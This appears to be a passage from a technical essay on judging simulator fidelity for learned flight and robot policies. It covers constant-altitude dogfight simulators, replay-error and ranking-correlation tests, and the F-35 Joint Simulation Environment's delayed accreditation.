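| True distance | 2.0 km | 2.5 km |
| Opponent's angle above the horizon | 0 degrees | 37 degrees |
| Own energy height | 9,190 m | 9,190 m |
| Opponent's energy height | 8,040 m | 9,540 m |

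A flat policy receives only the first two rows, which are identical for both opponents, so it must respond to both in the same way. The aircraft has 1,150 metres more energy height than the level opponent, and it can fly straight on and catch up. It has 350 metres less than the higher opponent. If it climbed 1,500 metres without any energy losses, it would slow to 182 metres per second and fall behind. If it flew straight on, it would pass underneath an opponent that could dive on it.

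Suppose attacking wins 70 percent of the time against a level opponent and 20 percent against a higher one, while turning away and coming back later wins 30 and 60 percent. If both situations are equally common, a policy that observes height can attack the level opponent and turn away from the higher one, winning 65 percent overall. A flat policy wins 45 percent whether it always attacks, always turns away, or chooses between them by coin toss, and more training cannot recover the 20-point difference. In practice the flat policy will attack, since it has only trained against level opponents.

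Memory does not help here as it did with delay. An opponent that slows down by climbing keeps its energy, but a map shows only the loss of speed. In a constant-altitude simulator, an aircraft that slows down has lost that energy for good, so a policy trained there with memory would learn to interpret the opponent's slowdown as lost energy.

A residual model fitted to real combat flights would have the same problem if its inputs were map positions, headings and speeds. It would learn the average of level and climbing flight, and fit neither. Fixing this means adding altitude to the equations and to the policy's inputs and commands, so the simulator would no longer be a constant-altitude one.

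### Holding altitude and choosing only headings

The best defense of constant-altitude training is to change the aircraft's task instead of the simulator. An altitude-hold controller keeps the real aircraft in a horizontal plane, and the learned policy chooses only headings, or headings and speeds. The simulator's model of the aircraft's own flight then has parametric errors, such as in the turn rate available at that altitude, instead of a structural one, and the remedies above apply.

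Dantas and colleagues come close to this design. Their policy replaces one part of a behaviour tree, a scripted decision structure. The scripted parts for avoiding collisions, reacting to threats and returning to base keep running and can take over. An engineer could add vertical manoeuvres to these scripted parts, such as a dive away from a missile, and leave the policy to choose headings.

For this to work, the aircraft must be able to make the turns the policy commands without losing height. When El Hariry and colleagues required a policy to hold 45 degrees of bank in simulation, the larger of their aircraft sank below the commanded path and the smaller one lost speed. The air-traffic policy of Osipychev and colleagues avoided this by using turns gentle enough for the Cessna to fly level.

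Distance also narrows the gap. Dantas and colleagues start their fights at least 20 nautical miles (37 km) apart. At that range, an opponent 1,500 metres higher is only 2.3 degrees above the horizon, and the true distance exceeds the map distance by about 30 metres, so the flat geometry is nearly exact. But the energy error does not shrink with distance, because a higher opponent still has 1,500 metres of height to turn into speed.

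An opponent that climbs at close range defeats the design, because the controller controls only its own aircraft's height. At 2 km, the wider cannon cone in the flat Swiss simulator would reach only about 350 metres above a level aircraft. An opponent climbing at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second gains 125 metres of height each second, so it leaves the cone in under three seconds, and the level aircraft cannot bring it back into the cone by turning. From 1,500 metres up, the opponent can wait, then dive and arrive at about 260 metres per second instead of 200.

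The simulation lemma describes the same weakness. Its loss adds up errors only along the path flown, so a constant-altitude model adds little loss while every aircraft stays near one height. Nobody in air traffic is trying to leave that height, but an opponent in a fight has a reason to go where the model is wrong, and may get there by accident the first time it pulls up.

If an engineer has the controller follow the opponent's height, a fixed rule determines when the aircraft trades speed for height. In the example, the aircraft would lose more than a quarter of its speed in a climb that the policy did not choose and was not trained on. For the policy to choose the height as well, as it does in *BVR Sim*, it has to be trained in a simulator that models changes in height.

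## How is a simulator's fidelity judged?

A simulator's fidelity is how closely it matches the real system. No single number describes it, because an error that ruins one use of a simulator may not matter in another. *Perspectives on Sim2Real Transfer for Robotics* (2020) summarises a proposal by Paull and colleagues that separates two uses: a simulator can be a teacher, which trains a policy, or a predictor, which forecasts how well a finished policy will do on the real machine. The flat air-traffic simulator that trained a policy for the Cessna was a good teacher, but its deliberately strict turn limit would have made it a poor predictor of how tightly the Cessna can turn.

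Training in a less realistic simulator can even improve transfer to the real world. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2023) found this with three robots that navigate by camera, but those robots walk on a floor and never have to choose a height.

To judge a simulator's fidelity, testers first state what it will be used for. They can then replay recorded flights, compare results in simulation and reality, put the simulator through an official approval process, or ask pilots to assess it.

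### Replaying a flight

The narrowest test takes the control signals from a real flight, feeds them to the simulator and compares the two motions. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, did this with a racing quadrotor whose policy sets the motor signals 730 times a second. They cut 160 half-second pieces from flight logs. For each piece, they started the simulated quadrotor in the real one's state and gave it the signals that the real motors had received. They call the difference the actuation playback gap:

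APG(t) = |φ_real(t) − φ_sim(t)|

Here φ is the rate of rotation about the three axes, t is the time since the start, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences on each axis. After 0.003 seconds the gap was 3.05 ± 1.17 degrees per second, and it kept growing.

Mysore and colleagues argue that a simulator needs to be accurate for only about 0.003 seconds, because their policy gets a new measurement every 0.0014 seconds and uses only the latest two. This argument suits a policy that controls rotation, because commands affect rotation almost at once. But a combat policy that dives to gain an advantage ten seconds later needs a simulator that stays accurate for ten seconds.

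The same researchers also replayed the pilot's commands instead of the motor signals. In this test the policy flies the simulated quadrotor itself and reacts to the simulated motion. The formula for this set-point playback gap is the same, but the source of the simulated motor signals differs:

Actuation playback: simulated motors follow π(s_real)
Set-point playback: simulated motors follow π(s_sim)

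The set-point playback gap averaged 6.48 ± 6.06 degrees per second, with spikes during aggressive manoeuvres. The team had predicted 9.80 ± 2.43 by adding the policy's tracking error in simulation (6.75) to the actuation playback gap (3.05). The measured average was lower than predicted, but the spread was more than twice as wide, so the average is a poor indicator of the gap during aggressive manoeuvres.

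In one 30-second flight, the policy's corrections kept the average gap at about 6.5 degrees per second, whereas the motor replay drifted badly within half a second. Those corrections can also hide a simulator's faults. Mysore and colleagues compared their new policies with an older network from their research group. In simulation, the two tracked commands almost equally well, with errors of 6.75 degrees per second for the new policies and 7.30 for the old network. In flight, the old network sent the motors rapidly oscillating signals, a problem that tracking error alone would not have revealed. The motors drew about 23 amps, compared with about 6 under the new policies, and overheated.

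### Later versions of the replay test

Aljalbout and colleagues describe a measure called offline replay error, which covers a whole recorded flight:

E = (1/T) Σ ‖s_sim(t) − s_real(t)‖²

T is the number of time steps and s is the state of the aircraft. Engineers can calculate E from old logs without flying again. However, the replay has no feedback to correct errors, so an early one affects every later step. The state also mixes units such as metres and degrees, so engineers have to decide how much weight to give each one. More fundamentally, the test covers only the situations in the logs, and logs of cautious flying leave out the extreme manoeuvres that a trained policy may use.

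The developers of *Crazyflow* refined the set-point test in June 2026. They used one conventional controller, flew the same paths in simulation and with a real drone, and measured the typical distance between the two positions. They repeated each flight five times and scored only the second of three laps, which leaves out the start and the stop. They also gave all four simulators in the comparison the real drone's mass and inertia. The gaps for a Crazyflie are in millimetres:

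| Path and time per lap | gym_pybullet_drones | CrazySim | Learning to Fly | Crazyflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal circle, 9 s | 47.1 | 104.1 | 87.9 | 18.3 |
| Horizontal circle, 3.5 s | 122.0 | Crashed too often | 226.1 | 60.0 |
| Vertical figure of eight, 10 s | 19.4 | 66.7 | 24.7 | 10.5 |
| Vertical figure of eight, 5.5 s | 40.1 | 101.9 | 52.8 | 20.6 |

CrazySim, which runs the drone's firmware, had the largest gaps of the four simulators, so running real flight code does not guarantee a close match. Flying the circle faster multiplied the other three simulators' gaps by 2.6 to 3.3, so a replay score holds only near the speeds at which it was measured. The comparison also favours Crazyflow, because its developers had measured these drones in detail.

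A simulator can match one quantity and miss another. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a learned controller that spins a car through a J-turn. The simulated and real cars rotated similarly, but the simulated car's peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real car's, and its body roll was only about a tenth as large. The researchers found these errors only by comparing matched simulated and real runs.

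Such comparisons are most useful when they lead to a correction. In *Task-Driven Closed-Loop Design Optimization of Passively Morphing Quadrotors* (2026), a simulator underestimated by 42 percent how far a quadrotor tilts after squeezing through a 20 cm gap. The real aircraft was 20 percent heavier than the simulated one, and its motors responded about 14 milliseconds late. After the researchers entered the real mass and inertia and fitted the motor response to flight logs, the error fell to 4 percent, so nearly all of it had come from wrong parameter values. Any error that remains after the best refit probably comes from something the simulator leaves out.

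### Does the simulator rank policies correctly?

Developers often use a simulator to choose between policies, which only requires it to rank them correctly. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested a simulator's rankings with nine policies that steer a wheeled robot to a goal. The researchers scanned a laboratory room to make a virtual copy and ran the same trips in both, for a total of 810 runs. The 405 runs in the real room took 40.5 hours.

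Their measure, the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient, is the ordinary correlation between the policies' simulated scores x and real scores y:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

A value near 1 means a policy with a higher simulated score also tends to do better in reality. A value near 0 means the simulated score doesn't help predict real performance. Five of the nine policies are enough to show the calculation. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the policy reaches the goal by a shorter path.

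| Policy | Real score | Simulated score, original settings | Simulated score, corrected settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| E | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

With the original settings, the average real score is 0.602 and the average simulated score is 0.76. The products of the deviations from these averages add up to 0.0154, the squared simulated deviations to 0.0142 and the squared real ones to 0.0473. The Pearson correlation is therefore r = 0.0154 / √(0.0142 × 0.0473) = 0.59. With the corrected settings, r is 0.87. Using all nine policies gives almost the same correlations, 0.60 with the original settings and 0.875 with the corrected ones.

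In the original simulator, a robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the policies had learned to use this as a shortcut. The real robot stops when it touches a wall. Kadian and colleagues switched off the sliding, and the correlation between success rates in simulation and reality rose from 0.18 to 0.844. They had tried many settings and kept the ones with the highest correlation for these nine policies in this room, so the correlation would probably be lower for new policies.

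One very weak policy can raise the correlation a lot. Without policy E, the correlation falls from 0.59 to 0.11 under the original settings and from 0.87 to 0.78 under the corrected ones. The original simulator could be used to separate a bad policy from the rest but hardly to rank the good ones, which developers need to do near the end of a project.

Correlation is also unaffected by a constant error. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulator reconstructed from a real scene ranked three kinds of robot-arm policy correctly on two tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, so it is useful for choosing a policy. But it is poor at predicting real success rates, because with one exception its rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low.

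Correlation also doesn't measure how serious a ranking error is. *SimFoundry* (2026) therefore adds the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in score among the wrongly ordered pairs that include it, then averages these differences over all policies. In the example above, the original settings put D above B, although B is 0.06 better in reality. The values for the five policies are 0, 0.06, 0.03, 0.06 and 0, which average 0.03. The corrected settings swap only B and C, which lowers the average to 0.012.

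### Recent evidence on ranking

Most of the recent tests use robot arms. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) ranks five policies in three simulators and on a real arm. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for the worst simulator and 0.70 for the best, rising to 0.875 for the best after the researchers briefly trained the policies on data from that simulator. A random ordering of five policies reaches 0.7 about 12 percent of the time, so a single correlation of that size is weak evidence.

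The middle simulator, with an average of 0.575, ranked the policies perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its rank correlation was zero when they changed the lighting and image quality. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports that fidelity also varied by task. Its simulated scores for picking up objects correlated at 0.96 with results from 752 real trials, but the evidence for opening and closing things was more limited and less certain.

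*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* also argues that policies should fail in a good simulator for the same reasons they fail in reality. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects hurt performance the most, followed by changes in the layout. Only the best of the simulators reproduced that order.

Some evidence also comes from flight. Mysore and colleagues noticed that policies they trained for more than about a million steps scored better in simulation but often flew worse.

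### Correcting many simulations with a few flights

A simulator that ranks policies well can still give the wrong success rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct the rate by running some scenarios both in simulation and for real. If n scenarios have both a real result Y and a simulated result f, and N more have only a simulated result, the estimate is:

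estimate = average of (Y − f) over the n pairs + average of f over the N simulations

Suppose an agent wins 80 percent of 1,000 simulated fights. Testers then run 20 more scenarios both in the simulator and in flight. The agent wins 16 of them (80 percent) in simulation and 13 (65 percent) in flight. The estimated real win rate is 80 + (65 − 80) = 65 percent.

The 20 flights alone would also give 65 percent, so the simulations help only if they reduce the uncertainty. That depends on how often the simulator correctly predicts the outcome of individual scenarios. If simulation and flight disagree in just three of the 20, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, compared with 11 from the flights alone. If they disagree in 11 of the 20 with the same totals, the standard error rises to 16, and the testers would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator.

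On robot arms, Badithela and colleagues' method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 percent. They also give an example where the gap between simulation and reality was too large for the simulator to help. The method requires testers to choose the real trials at random from all the situations they care about, so live dogfights flown only above 10,000 feet cannot correct a prediction about fights below that altitude.

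### Verification, validation and accreditation

The US Department of Defense divides the approval of a simulator into three parts. Verification checks that the software does what its designers intended. Validation checks that the simulator matches the real world closely enough for its intended use. Accreditation is the official decision to accept it for that use.

Researchers often publish comparisons between one simulator and another. El Hariry and colleagues compared theirs with JSBSim and found a correlation of 0.9999 between the altitude records, even when only one of the two simulators modelled ground effect. Only the airspeed record showed the difference clearly. The team also tuned a controller in their own simulator, used it to fly an aircraft in X-Plane, a commercial simulator, and rightly called the result qualitative evidence.

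Sun and colleagues test their drone policies in a simulator other than the one that trained them before any real flight, to expose behavior that depends on one simulator's quirks. This is sensible, but two simulators can share the same mistake. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) is unusually explicit about this limit. It simulates a drone that takes off vertically and then flies on a wing, and it lists stall, the transition between vertical and winged flight, and the actual forces among the things its researchers did not test.

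NASA's 2008 standard for models and simulations, written after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, rates credibility from 0 to 4 on eight factors. Verification and validation are separate factors, so a simulator with flawless code that has been checked against little real data scores high on verification and low on validation.

### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

The test plan for the F-35 fighter required 64 trials in the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), a simulator at a naval air station in Maryland where pilots fly networked cockpits. Eleven trials covered defensive air combat, 22 covered defence against cruise missiles, and 31 combined several kinds of attack. The trials needed modern enemy systems in large numbers, which the test ranges did not have.

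The F-35 chapter of the fiscal year 2021 annual report from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, describes validation as comparing the simulator with F-35 flight-test data, both part by part and as a whole system. DOT&E required the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) to represent the aircraft's performance and the threats accurately. Testers could use flight data to check whether the simulated F-35 behaved like the real one, but they could not directly check whether a whole fight against those threats was realistic, because nobody could fly that fight on a range.

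The F-35 programme office took over the project from Lockheed Martin in 2015 and expected to finish in 2017. The schedule then slipped by nearly a year every year. In 2019, DOT&E thought the aircraft model, known as "F-35 In-A-Box", and the threat environment were likely to meet the requirements. A year later, it reported that the JSE was more than three years late. It also worried about a decision to put the training systems office in charge, because the JSE still needed enough fidelity for scored tests. An independent review in May 2021 concluded that the project needed more money and people. According to DOT&E, the programme had underestimated the work needed to integrate and accredit such a complex simulation.

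The F-35 simulator was accredited "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, eight years after the handover. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* chapter for 2023 lists 65 remaining deficiencies in the aircraft model, the simulated battlespace, and other friendly and enemy models. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds, judged the tests adequate and let them go ahead. Pilots flew all 64 trials in September 2023.

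The delay held up the F-35 programme because the Pentagon wanted the trial results before deciding on full-rate production. When the trials ended, manufacturers had built more than 900 F-35s, but the programme was still formally in initial testing and low-rate production (Breaking Defense, 2023). The delay also set back preparations for testing the next generation of F-35 software, Block 4, for which the simulator needs an updated aircraft model.

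An accreditation covers a particular version of an aircraft and a particular use. The commander of AFOTEC, the US Air Force's operational test centre, wants to extend the JSE to other aircraft and future test programmes, and each new use would need its own evidence. Learned policies make this harder because engineers may retrain them within hours.

### Tolerances for pilot-training simulators

In US civil aviation, the FAA must qualify a simulator under Part 60 of the aviation regulations before an airline can count time in it as required training. Testers compare the simulator with flight-test data for each manoeuvre, and the two must match within a set tolerance. In a normal climb, for example, the airspeed must match within 3 knots and the climb rate within 5 percent or 100 feet per minute. In a roll test, the roll rate must match within 10 percent or 2 degrees per second.

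These tolerances suit pilots, who fly mostly in ordinary conditions and adapt to small differences. A simulator passes even if its aircraft rolls 9 percent too fast, but a learned policy may come to depend on the extra roll rate in every turn reversal.

Civil simulator tests also cover a fixed list of conditions, such as climbs, approaches, landings and engine failures. In 2016 the FAA added requirements for simulators that teach recovery from full stalls, because the older tests gave too little assurance that a simulator was accurate beyond the stall. A fighter policy may spend much of its time in states that no civil list includes, such as rolling hard at maximum lift while diving. Search's F-16 agents or the X-62A's would meet such states far more often than an airline pilot, so passing the listed tests is weak evidence that a simulator is accurate there.

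### What pilots can and cannot judge

Pilots can catch errors for which nobody has written a test. Gorton and colleagues report that simulated opponents in pilot training are generally predictable and unrealistic, and that instructors have to control much of their behaviour by hand. They cite four requirements for realistic behaviour that flight-dynamics tests don't measure: reading the tactical situation, acting on it, changing behaviour with the circumstances and helping to teach.

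Experts also help build the simulated opponents. Traditionally, developers interview them, turn their answers into a conceptual model and program it as a script. Gorton and colleagues warn that knowledge gets lost between these steps. An expert who helped write a script may also recognise familiar ideas in it and overrate its realism.

How realistic a simulator looks is a weaker test of its fidelity for a policy than for a person. According to Search, simulations are good at letting people see similarities with the real world, but some of those features, such as the cockpit layout and the sense of motion, may be irrelevant to a machine. Conversely, a delay of 100 milliseconds can ruin a learned controller but be invisible to somebody watching a replay.

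Pilots judge a simulator by what they have seen aircraft do, so they are unreliable on manoeuvres that people avoid. A pilot who had seen the Have Remy agent's pushed turn in a simulator could reasonably have taken it for a simulator error, but the real aircraft flew it. A pilot's objection is therefore a good reason to test a manoeuvre in a better simulator or replay it on an aircraft, but not to reject it outright.

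### Applying the tests to a constant-altitude simulator

A replay test would reveal some of the faults in the flat Swiss simulator. After ten seconds of a level 5 g turn at 600 knots, the real aircraft's heading would be 39 degrees ahead of the simulated one's. An engineer could then raise the turn-rate limit for that speed and repeat the test. With enough adjustments, the simulator might match every level turn in the logs.

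Comparing a flat simulator's horizontal track with a flight log does not test climbing. Suppose the real aircraft climbs at 30 degrees for eight seconds at a steady 250 metres per second. It gains 1,000 metres of height and covers 1,732 metres horizontally. If an engineer feeds the airspeed to the simulator, the simulated aircraft covers 2,000 metres, an error of 268 metres. If the engineer feeds in the ground speed instead, the error disappears. Neither test checks the 1,000 metres of height, because the simulator produces no height to compare with the log.

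Seen from above, the vertical figure of eight in the Crazyflow comparison is a line that the drone flies back and forth. *AgiPIX* (2026) gives a drone's tracking errors on two paths. On a horizontal figure of eight, the error was 6.4 cm in simulation and 14.0 cm in flight, about 2.2 times as large. On a spiral that climbs and descends, it was 3.7 cm in simulation and 10.5 cm in flight, about 2.8 times as large. Two paths are too few to prove that height caused the difference, but a test on the horizontal path alone would not have measured the error in the climb.

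A ranking test can show what is lost by leaving out altitude, as long as opponents in the more realistic simulator can climb. The Swiss group could run its 16 commander designs in both of its simulators and calculate how well the two sets of win rates correlate. A high correlation would support using the flat simulator to choose between commanders, though JSBSim only approximates real flight. The comparison would leave out policies that dive to gain speed, and commanders would lose for different reasons in the two simulators.

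Official tests are better at exposing omissions because they are based on what the aircraft does rather than what the simulator computes. The Swiss simulator might well pass verification, since its aircraft probably turn at exactly the rates in the published table. It would fail the first climb test on a Part 60 list because its climb rate is always zero. Officials could still accredit it for a use that involves only level flight, with altitude listed as the first limitation.

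Whether pilots notice that a simulator holds altitude constant may depend on which view they are shown. On a map, two simulated fighters circling for position look much like the ground tracks of a real dogfight. An expert could find them convincing, which is one reason to treat the Swiss group's untested claim of realism with caution. From a cockpit view, a fighter pilot would probably soon notice that neither aircraft ever climbs.
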